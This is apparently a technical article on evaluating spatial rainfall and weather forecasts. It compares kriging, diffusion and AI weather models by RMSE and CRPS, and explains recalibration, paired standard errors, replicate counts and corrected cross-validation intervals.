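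Castruccio reports each score relative to the kriging method that did best on it in 2020, which was archive kriging for RMSE and censored-Gaussian kriging for the CRPS. The two published ratios therefore compare the diffusion model with different kriging methods. Dividing one published ratio by another gives both scores a common baseline. The table shows the change in each score relative to archive kriging, accurate to about one percentage point. Negative values indicate a better score.

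| Cells observed | Archive | Censored-Gaussian, RMSE | Censored-Gaussian, CRPS | Diffusion, RMSE | Diffusion, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 years | +2% | −10% | +2% | −13% |
| 2% | 10 years | +3% | −7% | −2% | −17% |
| 2% | 30 years | +2% | −7% | −4% | −18% |
| 0.5% | 3 years | +1% | −10% | +3% | −9% |
| 0.5% | 10 years | +2% | −9% | +2% | −11% |
| 0.5% | 30 years | +1% | −9% | −2% | −14% |

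The two kriging methods rank in opposite orders on RMSE and CRPS in all six settings. Archive kriging has a 1 to 3% lower RMSE than censored-Gaussian kriging but a 7 to 11% higher CRPS. Castruccio's 95% intervals, obtained by resampling whole days, exclude a tie on either score in every setting.

The shape of the distribution is a likely reason. Archive kriging predicts a normal distribution whose width, as usual with kriging, doesn't depend on the day's readings. Castruccio moved any probability below zero to 0 mm before scoring, as in the rain example above. In that example, this kind of forecast had a CRPS 15% too high.

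With 2% of the cells observed, archive kriging's Brier score was 2 to 4% better than censored-Gaussian kriging's for predicting more than 25 mm of rain, and the two scores were within 3% of each other at 10 mm. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds, so most of archive kriging's disadvantage must come from other amounts, probably light rain. Someone using this network to issue heavy-rain warnings would have had reason to prefer archive kriging despite its worse CRPS. With only 0.5% of the cells observed, censored-Gaussian kriging was 2 to 4% better at both thresholds.

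For the diffusion model, Castruccio highlights the case with 10 years of archive and 0.5% of the cells observed, and concludes that the model predicted the distribution better than kriging but the mean worse. This is true when the comparison is with archive kriging, since the diffusion model's RMSE is 2% higher and its CRPS 11% lower. Compared with censored-Gaussian kriging, however, its RMSE is about the same and its CRPS is 2% lower, so the two scores hardly disagree.

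Part of the 2% deficit in RMSE may come from the number of samples. The diffusion model's point forecast is the average of only 32 random maps, so it contains sampling noise. If the samples are independent and calibrated, this noise raises the expected squared error by a fraction of 1/32 and the RMSE by about 1.5%. The fair estimator of the CRPS corrects for the limited number of samples, but RMSE does not. With several hundred samples, the diffusion model might have roughly tied with archive kriging on RMSE in this setting. The 2% deficit is also too small to resolve with Castruccio's wider secondary intervals.

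If every method had submitted its median, the MAE rankings might have been closer to the CRPS rankings than the RMSE rankings were, because the absolute error of the median is, apart from a factor of two, one of the quantile losses that make up the CRPS. Squared error is not one of these losses.

Castruccio also tested models that had never seen Alpine rain maps, and here he compared every score with the same reference, kriging fitted to the day's observations alone. With 2% of the cells observed, TabICL had an RMSE 3% higher than this reference and a CRPS 8% lower. A diffusion model trained on the Pyrenees had an RMSE 6% higher and a CRPS 7% lower, and one trained on the Carpathians had an RMSE 13% higher and a CRPS 2% lower. Although both diffusion models had a better CRPS than the reference, they scored worse on the chance of more than 25 mm of rain, by 11% for the Carpathian model.

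## Models that give only a point forecast and models trained on one score

A method that gives only point forecasts, such as inverse distance weighting, has a CRPS equal to its MAE. A calibrated probabilistic model with normal errors can therefore have a lower CRPS even if its errors are up to 41% larger. If the point model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 mm and the probabilistic model's have a standard deviation of 1.3 mm, the point model's CRPS is 0.80 mm and the probabilistic model's is 0.73 mm.

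In *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*, Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022) compared three-day forecasts of the air temperature about 1.5 km above sea level at 2,048 grid points around the world. A simple neural network had an MAE of 2.37 K, and the average temperature for the time of year had an MAE of 2.90 K. When they turned the seasonal average into a distribution, based on how far past temperatures had differed from it, its CRPS was 2.04 K. It used only the date, while the network used the current state of the atmosphere, so it beat the network's point forecasts with less information. After the same conversion, the network had a CRPS of 1.67 K and again beat the seasonal average.

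### Whether the penalty is fair

The argument for the penalty is that forecasts should be scored as users receive them, and some users, such as an official planning an evacuation, need probabilities. Announcing the CRPS in advance also gives every entrant the chance to supply a distribution. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, devised a way to avoid the penalty for weather models, but they still call announcing the score in advance "principally superior" for contests.

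The argument against it is that the CRPS treats a point forecast as a claim of certainty, which few developers of point models would make. A simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They drew 10,000 values of a skewed quantity whose distribution depended on a hidden "weather state", and computed four point forecasts from that state. The last column gives the CRPS after they recalibrated each forecast into a distribution.

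| Point forecast | RMSE | MAE | CRPS after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| the weather state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 3.52 |
| mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 3.52 |
| median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 3.52 |

Each of the four forecasts can be worked out from any of the others, so they contain the same information and recalibration gives them the same score. The median is the best point forecast under absolute error, yet recalibrating it into a distribution lowers its CRPS from 5.00 to 3.52. In the split used by Arnold and colleagues, the difference of 1.48 is miscalibration, which here comes entirely from reporting one number instead of a distribution.

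The penalty makes sense for someone who must use the forecasts as they are, but it misleads someone choosing a method to develop further, because a distribution is easy to add.

### Turning point forecasts into distributions

The simplest way to convert a point forecast into a distribution is to use a normal distribution centred on the predicted value, with a standard deviation s equal to the root mean squared error of past forecasts. If the errors are normal with the same spread everywhere, this lowers the point model's CRPS in the first example from 0.80 to 0.56 mm, below the rival model's 0.73 mm. A hundred independent past errors are enough, since s is then typically within about 7% of the correct value, and an error of that size raises the CRPS by only about 0.1%.

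A contest with a single field has no past days to learn from, but the analyst can hide the known stations one at a time and predict each from the others. For the Swiss rainfall data this would give 100 errors, though they would contain less information than 100 independent errors because those at neighbouring stations are related. It also makes sense to fit a larger width for places far from any gauge.

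EasyUQ converts point forecasts into predictive distributions without assuming a shape for those distributions. It uses isotonic distributional regression, the method that Arnold and colleagues use for recalibration. It assumes only that high outcomes are never less likely when the forecast is higher.

Suppose the archive contains five days with forecasts of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 mm and readings of 0, 3, 1, 2 and 12 mm. To estimate the probability of at most 2 mm, the method assigns 1 to each day when the reading was at most 2 mm and 0 to each other day. In order of the forecast, this gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The method assumes that the probability never rises as the forecast increases. The middle three numbers do rise, so the method replaces each with their average, which gives 1, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0. After a forecast of 1, 2 or 4 mm, the estimated probability of at most 2 mm is 2/3. Repeating this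 for every threshold produces a full distribution for each forecast in the archive, and interpolation covers the forecasts in between. No other set of distributions that satisfies the assumption has a lower average CRPS on the archive.

Walz and colleagues tested several conversions on forecasts from HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. For temperature, they used the 2,048 grid points, with an archive from 2010 to 2016 and a test period of 2017 and 2018. For rain, they used daily totals at Frankfurt Airport, with an archive from 2007 to 2014 and a test period of 2015 and 2016. One conversion, conformal prediction, roughly adds each past error to the new forecast.

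| Forecast | CRPS for temperature, 3 days ahead (K) | CRPS for rain, 1 day ahead (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| HRES point forecast | 0.998 | 1.125 |
| normal distribution of fitted width | 0.748 | 1.244 |
| the same, with negative rain moved to zero | | 1.013 |
| conformal prediction | 0.731 | 0.886 |
| EasyUQ | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| ECMWF's set of 51 model runs | 0.696 | 0.752 |

For temperature, every conversion lowered the score by about a quarter. For rain, converting to a normal distribution gave a worse score than leaving the point forecast as it was. A few very wet days inflate the fitted width, and the forecast keeps that width even on days when the model correctly predicts no rain. On such a day the point forecast scores a perfect 0, while the normal distribution scores 0.23 times its standard deviation. An organiser who converts point forecasts with a poorly chosen distribution can therefore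 make them look worse than they are.

EasyUQ scored better than the 51 model runs for rain one and two days ahead. This is partly because the runs predict averages over grid cells, whereas the test used a single gauge, and Walz and colleagues had not corrected the runs for this difference. From the third day onwards, the 51 runs scored better.

EasyUQ gives every forecast of 10 mm the same distribution, whether the nearest gauge is 1 km or 50 km away, which is a drawback for maps. A converted point model will therefore still tend to have a worse CRPS than an equally accurate model that predicts where its errors are large. This difference is fair, because the second model provides information that the first lacks.

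### Potential CRPS for weather models

Gneiting and colleagues wanted to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models with physics-based ones. Researchers usually rank such models by RMSE, which may favour AI models because many of them learn by minimising squared error, while physics-based models don't minimise any particular score. Gneiting and colleagues therefore applied EasyUQ to each model's forecasts and the outcomes in the test period itself, and reported the average CRPS of the resulting distributions, which they call the potential CRPS. It measures how well the best distribution based on a model's output could have done, so it ignores bias. For example, a rainfall map in centimetres would get the same potential CRPS as the same map in millimetres.

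They used 2020 forecasts from WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark. The AI models were GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, and the physics-based model was HRES. The models forecast air pressure at sea level, temperature at 2 m and wind speed at 10 m, each one, three, five, seven and ten days ahead. With two forecasts a day, there were about 730 cases at each of 29,040 grid points. They fitted EasyUQ separately at each point and averaged the scores, weighting them by latitude.

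When all three models started from ECMWF's operational estimate of the current weather, GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS for all 15 combinations of variable and lead time. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES for pressure and wind but did worse for temperature. Temperature scores ranged from about 0.20 K one day ahead to just under 1 K ten days ahead.

However, GraphCast had an advantage here. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) notes that its developers had fine-tuned this version on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. Another version was trained only on data up to 2019, but its forecasts started from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that uses observations from several hours after the forecast's starting time. That version also generally came first for pressure and wind, whether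 it was scored against ERA5 or the operational estimates. For temperature, the ranking depended on this choice. The evidence for GraphCast is therefore stronger for pressure and wind than for temperature.

Gneiting and colleagues also compared the potential CRPS of HRES with the actual CRPS of ECMWF's operational set of forecasts. The two were close at most grid points. The potential CRPS was somewhat lower than the actual CRPS one day ahead and higher seven and ten days ahead, when a set of model runs contains more information than one run.

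### The objection to fitting on the test data

The potential CRPS uses the outcomes twice, once to build the distributions and once to score them, which makes every model look better than it is. If the readings never fall as the forecasts rise, EasyUQ gives each reading a probability of 1 and the score is a perfect zero. With three test locations, a useless model has a one in six chance of achieving this. Some models benefit more than others. A map of random numbers will usually score better than a map with the same value everywhere, because EasyUQ can use the random numbers to fit some of the noise.

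The effect shrinks as the test set grows. Gneiting and colleagues consider the method suitable for test sets of several hundred to a few thousand cases, which would include the 367 test stations of the Swiss contest and the 808 of the German one. They describe the result as slightly optimistic, but argue that this is roughly offset because forecasting centres use more sophisticated conversions than EasyUQ.

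Biegert and colleagues tested the objection by fitting EasyUQ to Pangu-Weather and HRES forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and scoring it on 2020. They used the threshold-weighted CRPS above a location's historical 99th percentile and below its 1st. The scores became much worse, about six times as high for pressure one day ahead. This increase was larger than the difference between the models but similar for both, and the ranking mostly stayed the same. The ordinary CRPS would probably change much less, because two years of forecasts contain only about 15 cases above a 99th percentile. The potential CRPS is therefore more trustworthy for ranking models than for judging how good their distributions would be in use.

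Fitting on separate data avoids the problem, but EasyUQ gives probability only to values in its archive, so it rules out any new record. If the archive is part of the history that defines the records, every model gets the same score for predicting record-breaking events.

The extreme events also show the difference between missing information and poor calibration. Although an earlier study had found that physics-based models predicted record-breaking weather better, Biegert and colleagues found that GraphCast had a lower potential score than HRES for every type of monthly record they examined, at every lead time. They suggest that AI models trained on squared error predict extreme values too rarely, even though their higher forecasts still tend to precede higher outcomes. EasyUQ corrects this, but someone who reads the raw map will still miss the extremes.

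### What a network learns from each score

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to lower its average score on past data, so the choice of score determines what kind of map the network produces.

Suppose a storm will bring 20 mm of rain to one of two towns, with equal probability, and none to the other. A map that puts the storm in one town has no error half the time and an error of 20 mm in both towns the rest of the time, so its mean squared error is 200. A map with 10 mm in both towns is always wrong by 10 mm, so its mean squared error is 100. A network trained on squared error will learn to draw the second map, although neither town will get 10 mm. Several days ahead, a storm has many possible tracks, and averaging over them removes most of the detail.

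Either map has an average CRPS of 10 mm, because the CRPS of a point forecast equals its absolute error. A model that gives each town a 50% chance of 20 mm and a 50% chance of no rain scores 5 mm. A network has to produce different maps on different runs to get the better score.

Developers make this possible by feeding random numbers into the network along with the current weather. The network makes two or more forecasts from the same starting point, and the developers score them with the sample formula for the CRPS. The first term pulls the samples towards the observed value, and the second pushes them apart.

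When a model is trained on the fair CRPS with two samples, the score is zero if one sample matches the observation exactly, wherever the other lies. The score then doesn't penalise the other sample's error. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a mixture of 95% fair CRPS and 5% ordinary CRPS. If the second sample is wrong by 8 mm, the fair score is 0, the ordinary score is 2 mm and the mixture is 0.1 mm, which is enough for training to move that sample towards the observation.

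### Results from weather models

GraphCast, published in 2023, belongs to the first generation of AI weather models, which developers trained on squared error. These models don't estimate the uncertainty of their forecasts. Running several of them together doesn't solve this, because the resulting sets of forecasts tend to have too little spread, according to Lang and colleagues.

ECMWF first trained its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) on squared error, and the system's wind maps lose small-scale detail between one and ten days ahead. AIFS-CRPS has a largely similar design but was trained on the CRPS mixture, and its individual forecasts show no visible blurring after ten days. Lang and colleagues compared 50 of its forecasts with 50 from ECMWF's physics-based model, for starting dates from February to September 2024. For most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere,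 AIFS-CRPS improved both the CRPS and the RMSE of the average forecast by about 5 to 20%. It was often worse high in the atmosphere, where the training gave errors little weight, and its rain forecasts were worse after about eight days. According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), ECMWF began running AIFS-CRPS operationally on 1 July 2025.

Google's functional generative networks are also trained on the CRPS. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) compared 56 of the networks' forecasts with 56 from GenCast, Google's earlier diffusion model, on weather from 2023. The new model's CRPS was better in 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, and 6.5% better on average. The RMSE of its average forecast was better in every combination, and 5.8% better on average. The new model was also much larger,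 but Alet and colleagues report that a stripped-down version beat GenCast on almost every measure.

In both cases, a model trained on the CRPS also had a lower RMSE. This is expected of a good distribution, because its mean is the best forecast under squared error. The benefit applies only to the average of many samples. A single sample from a calibrated model has an RMSE about 41% higher than the mean's, because the sample and the outcome each vary around the mean by the same amount. A user who wants one map therefore has to choose between a realistic sample and a smooth average with smaller errors.

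Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training score, since the physics-based model doesn't learn from a score and GenCast learned by removing noise from weather maps. The cleanest test would be to train the same network twice, once on each score, and report both RMSE and CRPS. The comparison between the two ECMWF networks comes closest, but its evidence is about blurring. A model can also improve on CRPS without improving on RMSE, as Castruccio's comparison of the diffusion model with archive kriging showed.

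There is little reason to expect improvements to carry over in the other direction. Training on squared error can make point forecasts more accurate, which lowers their CRPS, but the network doesn't learn to estimate the size of its errors. GraphCast's low potential CRPS shows that its point forecasts are informative, but EasyUQ generated the predictive distributions from them.

Training on the CRPS doesn't guarantee the right spread on new data. A network usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on later weather, so it learns a spread that is too small. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) address this in Google's latest model by switching off random parts of the network. During training, they switch off the same parts for all the samples in a step, so the network can't use these gaps to create spread. When forecasting, they switch off different parts for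 each sample, which widens the distribution. They found this important for maintaining the spread of a larger model. They report a new state of the art in probabilistic forecasts up to 15 days ahead, and substantially lower temperature errors than competing global models, even at weather stations withheld from training.

*Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) describes another model that applies the score to more than individual grid points. One training stage separates each map into five bands, from fine to coarse detail, and applies the 95% fair mixture to each, so errors in broad patterns count separately from errors in small features.

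Ranking a model by the CRPS when it was trained on the CRPS raises the same fairness concern as ranking GraphCast by RMSE. Gneiting and colleagues consider this much less of a concern for distributions, because every strictly proper score has the same ideal forecast. But no real model reaches that ideal, and the CRPS penalises overconfidence only lightly. A comparison that includes models trained on the CRPS should therefore also report their coverage, which they were not trained to optimise.

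## Measuring uncertainty with many replicates

A method can get the best score on a single field by luck. In the first KAUST contest, the organisers published the RMSE of kriging with the true model and parameters, which no method can beat on average. Castruccio reports that the best of the 31 submissions still had a lower RMSE than the true model on fourteen of the sixteen Gaussian fields. The margins were tiny, but the leading submissions were so close that luck largely decided which came first. Scoring models on many replicates averages out much of this luck and shows how much of it remains.

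### What can serve as a replicate

Simulated fields are the cleanest replicates, because 20 fields simulated from one model are 20 independent instances of the same task. The average difference between two methods on these fields generalises to other fields from that model, though not necessarily to real rain. The sixteen KAUST fields are not replicates of one task, because each has its own combination of smoothness, correlation range and noise.

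Even simulated fields can accidentally depend on one another. A computer takes its random numbers from a long fixed sequence, and a seed sets the starting point. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, recommend setting the seed only once, at the start of the study. They show a badly seeded example in which three of the four values in the second simulated dataset also appear in the first. In the second KAUST contest, Castruccio found correlations of 0.91 and 0.96 between the test values of two supposedly separate datasets, which together provide little more information than one. He suspects that they shared a seed.

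For real weather, separate days are the natural replicates. They show how two models would compare on other days in the same region and climate.

A researcher with data for only one day can hide a random fifth of the stations, score the models, and repeat this with another random fifth. The repeats show how much the result depends on the choice of hidden stations, but not how much it depends on the weather, because they all use the same day.

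Refitting with new random seeds matters for neural networks because their training starts from random numbers. When Castruccio refitted 26 methods to the satellite temperatures, 23 reproduced their RMSE exactly. The RMSEs of the other three, whose seeds he had not fully fixed, changed by up to 0.046 °C, or 3%, which is as large as some of the differences between models. Fixing every seed makes a result reproducible but doesn't show how much it would vary with other seeds.

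| Replicate | What changes | What the standard error describes |
|---|---|---|
| simulated field | the field and its noise | other fields from the same simulator |
| day | the weather | other days in the same climate |
| random hold-out of one dataset | the choice of hidden stations | other splits of the same data |
| refit with a new seed | the random numbers in training | other training runs on the same data |

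Scores at test locations within one field are correlated, because a storm that a model predicts badly causes errors at many neighbouring locations. The locations therefore can't be treated as replicates. If the scores at n locations have an average correlation of r between pairs, their mean is only as precise as the mean of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent scores. In the Alpine rain experiment, each model given 2% of the map predicted 7,517 cells. With an average correlation of 0.05, the mean score over those cells would be only as precise as the mean of about 20 independent scores.

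### Paired differences

To compare two models on R replicates, an analyst first averages each model's absolute errors over the test locations within each replicate. This gives one MAE per model per replicate. Subtracting one model's MAE from the other's gives R paired differences, with a mean d and a standard deviation s. Then

standard error = s/√R

95% interval = d ± t · s/√R,

where t comes from Student's t distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 2.09 for 20 replicates and approaches 1.96 as R grows. The analyst then repeats the calculation with the CRPS.

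Suppose there are 20 replicates, each model's MAE varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.10 mm, and the two models' MAEs have a correlation of 0.95. The variance of the difference is

0.10² + 0.10² − 2 × 0.95 × 0.10² = 0.001,

so the differences have a standard deviation of 0.0316 mm and their mean has a standard error of 0.0316/√20 = 0.0071 mm. An analyst who ignored the pairing and treated the two sets of MAEs as unrelated would get a standard error of √(0.10²/20 + 0.10²/20) = 0.0316 mm, which is 4.5 times as large. If the mean difference is 0.03 mm, the paired interval runs from 0.015 to 0.045 mm and clearly excludes a tie. The unpaired one runs from −0.034 to 0.094 mm. Without pairing, it would take 400 replicates to reach a standard error of 0.0071 mm.

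Pairing helps so much because a day that is hard to predict is usually hard for every model, and subtracting one model's score from another's removes this shared difficulty. Morris and colleagues therefore recommend simulating the data once and giving every method the same datasets, even if the methods run in different software. In a spatial comparison, the models should also use the same gauges and predict at the same test locations.

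The MAE and the CRPS need separate intervals because their differences can vary by different amounts. Suppose that model A's MAE is 0.030 mm higher than model B's, with a standard error of 0.0071 mm, and its CRPS is 0.010 mm lower, with a standard error of 0.004 mm. Both intervals exclude zero, so the two scores rank the models in opposite orders. If the standard error for MAE were 0.02 mm, the MAE interval would include zero, and the data would show only that A has the better CRPS. The order on MAE would remain open, which is different from showing that the models tie. The two intervals are not independent evidence, since the days sampled can by chance favour the same model on both scores.

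The percentage difference between two models depends on whether we average the scores before dividing or average the daily ratios. Suppose model A has a CRPS of 4.0 mm on a stormy day and 0.2 mm on a nearly dry one, while model B has 3.6 mm and 0.3 mm. B's average score is 7% lower than A's. But B's score is 0.9 times A's on the first day and 1.5 times A's on the second, so the average ratio is 1.2, which makes B look 20% worse. Averaging the scores before dividing, as Castruccio does, keeps the percentage consistent with the ranking by average score.

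The t interval also requires the mean difference to be roughly normal. With 20 replicates, a single extreme storm can account for most of the mean, so the analyst should plot the differences before trusting the interval. Failed runs can also bias the comparison. One of Castruccio's methods, a Gaussian process that warps the map, produced predictions for only 18 of the 29 leaderboards. If a model tends to fail on difficult fields and the analyst omits those fields from only that model's average, the failures improve its score. The analyst should compare the two models on the fields both completed and report how many each failed on.

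### Where to take the root in RMSE

If every replicate has the same number of test locations, averaging the absolute errors or CRPS values within each replicate and then across replicates gives the same result as averaging over all locations at once. For RMSE, the result depends on whether the analyst takes the square root before or after averaging across replicates.

Suppose model A has an RMSE of 1 mm on one field and 7 mm on another, and model B has 4.5 mm on both. If we average the two RMSEs, A ranks first with 4.0 mm against 4.5 mm. But B has the lower error if we average the squared errors over both fields before taking the root, because A's error is then 5.0 mm and B's is still 4.5 mm. The second KAUST contest averaged the RMSEs of its datasets. In the Alpine experiment, Castruccio pooled the squared errors of all cells and days before taking the root, which gives the stormiest days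 more influence.

If the analyst takes the square root before averaging over replicates, each replicate has its own RMSE and the paired procedure applies unchanged. Taking the root after averaging leaves only one RMSE per model. The analyst can then apply the procedure to the mean squared errors, which rank the models in the same order, or use the bootstrap described below to get an interval for the RMSEs. Either order is defensible, but analysts should state which one they used when they publish an RMSE.

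### How many replicates to use

In a simulation study, statisticians call the standard error due to the limited number of simulated datasets the Monte Carlo standard error. For a mean difference it is s/√R, so the number of replicates for a target precision is

R = (s / target)².

In the example, s is 0.0316 mm. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 mm takes 40 replicates, and reducing it to 0.001 mm takes 1,000. Halving the standard error always takes four times as many replicates.

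If the aim is to detect a difference of a certain size, the standard error should be about that size divided by 2.8, which gives an 80% chance that the 95% interval will exclude zero. In the example, detecting a difference of 0.02 mm takes slightly more than 20 replicates.

The analyst has to estimate s from a small pilot run. According to Morris and colleagues' formula for normally distributed results, a standard deviation estimated from 20 replicates is uncertain by about 16%, so the calculated R could easily be off by a third. Rounding R up generously is sensible.

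*Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) describes how to calculate the number of simulations needed to estimate a mean Brier score. A first run of 100 simulations per setting gave a worst-case variance of 0.2 for the squared errors. With 10,000 test cases in each simulation and a target standard error of 0.0001, the required number was 0.2/(10,000 × 0.0001²) = 2,000 simulations. Dividing by the number of test cases assumes that they are independent. Test cases on a map are not independent, so the same formula would give far too few replicates. A spatial study should instead use the variance of the paired differences between whole replicates.

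Fixing R in advance also matters, because an analyst who keeps adding replicates until the interval excludes zero will eventually find a difference between two equally good models. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) describes a simulation study in which the number of replicates was set from a pilot run and not changed after the main results were known. The study used 500 replicates for established methods and 150 or 200 for slower pretrained models. A paired comparison between a fast and a slow model can use only the replicates that both completed.

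Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 simulation studies from one volume of a medical statistics journal. In 93 of them, the researchers did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors. Of the 87 that stated the number of simulations and could have justified it, only four gave a reason, which in one case was mainly computing time.

### Repeated hold-outs of one dataset

Many spatial studies have only one dataset, so researchers split it at random many times. The resulting scores are not independent replicates, because the splits reuse the same stations. When each split holds out 20% of the stations, two test sets share a fifth of their stations on average, and two training sets share four fifths.

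Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, worked out what this does to the standard error. Let v be the variance of the score difference from one split, over all the datasets and splits that could have arisen, and let ρ be the correlation between the differences from two splits of the same dataset. The mean of J splits has variance

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J).

However many splits the analyst makes, this never falls below vρ. But the variance S² observed among the splits averages only v(1 − ρ), because it misses whatever all the splits have in common. The usual standard error, S/√J, therefore shrinks towards zero as J grows, even though no new data have arrived. The correct variance is, on average,

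S² (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)).

We can't determine ρ from the splits. Nadeau and Bengio proved that the splits allow no general unbiased estimate of the variance of the mean. In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) proved a similar result for K-fold cross-validation, a common scheme that divides the data into K parts and holds out each part once.

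Nadeau and Bengio therefore proposed a rough guess for ρ, namely the share of the data in the test set. With n₁ training stations and n₂ test stations, the corrected standard error is

S √(1/J + n₂/n₁).

With 20 splits and 20% held out, the correction raises the expression under the root from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, so the standard error grows by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Making 1,000 splits instead of 20 would reduce the uncorrected standard error from 0.22S to 0.03S, but the corrected one only from 0.55S to 0.50S.

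In simulations, Nadeau and Bengio found that the uncorrected test gave significant results far too often when the algorithms were equally good. The corrected test's false positive rate was about right or slightly too low, and using more than 15 splits added little power.

The correction can change whether a difference is statistically significant. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), 50 splits with 10% held out give a mean difference of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The correction raises the standard error from 0.0057 to 0.0145 and the p-value from 0.00006 to 0.09.

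The correction is also easy to misapply. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + n₂/n₁), but the right factor is √(1 + J n₂/n₁). That study used 10 splits (J = 10) and held out 25% of the data (n₂/n₁ = 1/3), so it multiplied by 1.15 instead of 2.08, and its intervals are only a little over half as wide as they should be.

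### The correction on spatial data

Fuglstad, Simpson and colleagues (2013), in *Non-stationary Spatial Modelling with Applications to Spatial Prediction of Precipitation*, compared two models of the logarithm of total precipitation in 1981 at 7,040 stations in the United States. One model had the same spatial correlation everywhere, and the other let the correlation vary across the country. They held out a random 20% of the stations, predicted their values from the rest, and repeated this 20 times. The more flexible model did better on both the CRPS and the log score.

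They presented the scores as box plots, with one box per model for each score and no standard errors or paired differences. Each box shows how much a model's score varies between splits, but much of that variation is common to both models and would cancel in the paired differences. Two boxes can therefore overlap even if one model has the better score on every split. The 20 paired differences, with the corrected standard error, would have been more informative.

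Even the corrected standard error would probably have been too small. Nadeau and Bengio assume that the data are independent and that a model's error on a test case depends little on which cases are in the training set. The second assumption seems the less serious problem. They warn that it may fail for methods that predict from the nearest neighbours, and both kriging and inverse distance weighting rely heavily on nearby stations. But their own simulations included a nearest-neighbour method, and with 10% held out, their estimates of the correlation between splits, for differences between two algorithms, ranged from about 0.05 to 0.12 across all their problems, close to the 0.10 that the correction uses.

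*Beyond Differences* (2026) estimates the correlation instead of assuming it, by averaging the overlap between test sets and the overlap between training sets, each weighted by its share of the variance. If three quarters of the variance came from the choice of test stations, the correlation with 20% held out would be 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. The factor for 20 splits would then be 3.4 instead of 2.4.

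The independence assumption is a bigger problem with spatial data. If each station had a fixed score difference that didn't depend on the training set, the correction would give the standard error of an average over 7,040 independent stations. But the stations all recorded the same year's weather. If 1981 suited the flexible model over half the country, every split would show the same advantage, and the spread among splits wouldn't reflect it. If the average correlation between score differences at pairs of stations were only 0.01, the corrected standard error from 20 splits would be about eight times too small.

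*When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026), which applies the corrected test to 100 splits of each of four datasets, points out that the correction does not turn a fixed dataset into a sample of organisations. Likewise, data from 1981 alone are not a sample of years, even with the correction. The correction is still better than none, and it gives a useful lower limit on the uncertainty. The data don't support a difference that isn't clear after the correction.

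Fuglstad and colleagues could have used other years of data as better replicates. Their dataset covered 102 other years, which they averaged into an extra explanatory variable to illustrate how it would change the estimated correlations. Fitting both models to each of 20 well-separated years would have taken about as many fits as the 20 splits and would have shown whether the flexible model's advantage holds from year to year. The stations with readings differ between years, and the dataset fills in missing readings with estimates, so the comparison should score predictions only against real readings.

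### Resampling whole days

For the Alpine rain experiment, Castruccio had 983 days and estimated uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws new test sets from the existing one. Each of his 10,000 resamples consisted of 983 days drawn at random with replacement, so some days appeared several times and about 37% didn't appear. On each resample, he computed the ratio between a model's score and the kriging reference's score. The interval was the middle 95% of these ratios, and he counted the difference as resolved if the interval excluded 1.

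The bootstrap and t intervals would nearly agree for the mean of paired differences over this many days. But the bootstrap also works for ratios and for an RMSE with the square root taken last, because it repeats the whole calculation on each resample.

Each resample includes either all of a day's cells or none of them. If a model misplaces a storm and gets hundreds of neighbouring cells wrong, those errors stay together and count as one event in the interval. Medical researchers do the same with patients. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a bootstrap for voice recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease. It resamples people rather than individual recordings, because recordings of the same person resemble each other.

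Drawing days one at a time does not account for dependence between days. More than half the days in the five-year test period are wet, so many wet days are consecutive, and one slow weather system can bring similar rain to the same valleys for several days. If a model's advantage tends to persist from one day to the next, the intervals are too narrow.

Economists deal with this problem when they compare forecasts over time. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, describe the standard method, the Diebold–Mariano test. It takes the series of score differences and replaces their variance with one that includes the covariances between nearby times. One version is

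γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − l/M) γₗ, with l running from 1 to M − 1,

where γ₀ is the ordinary variance, γₗ is the covariance between differences l days apart, and the analyst chooses the cut-off M. If the correlation is 0.3 after one day and 0.1 after two, and M is 3, the variance rises by 47% and the standard error by 21%.

A simpler remedy is to resample whole weeks, which also handles the gaps that dry days leave in a series of wet days. If the correlation between the differences on consecutive days is near zero, resampling individual days is good enough.

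Neither remedy works when the dependence lasts for a large part of the test period. Coroneo and Iacone show that the test then loses its ability to detect real differences and, beyond a certain point, often finds differences that don't exist. The risk is greatest in comparisons with a crude benchmark, which can be wrong in the same direction for a long time. In their example, the test failed to show that a simple statistical model predicted euro-area inflation better than a constant 2%, even at short horizons where the constant was less accurate. A model that fills in rain from the seasonal average could cause the same problem during a long wet spell.

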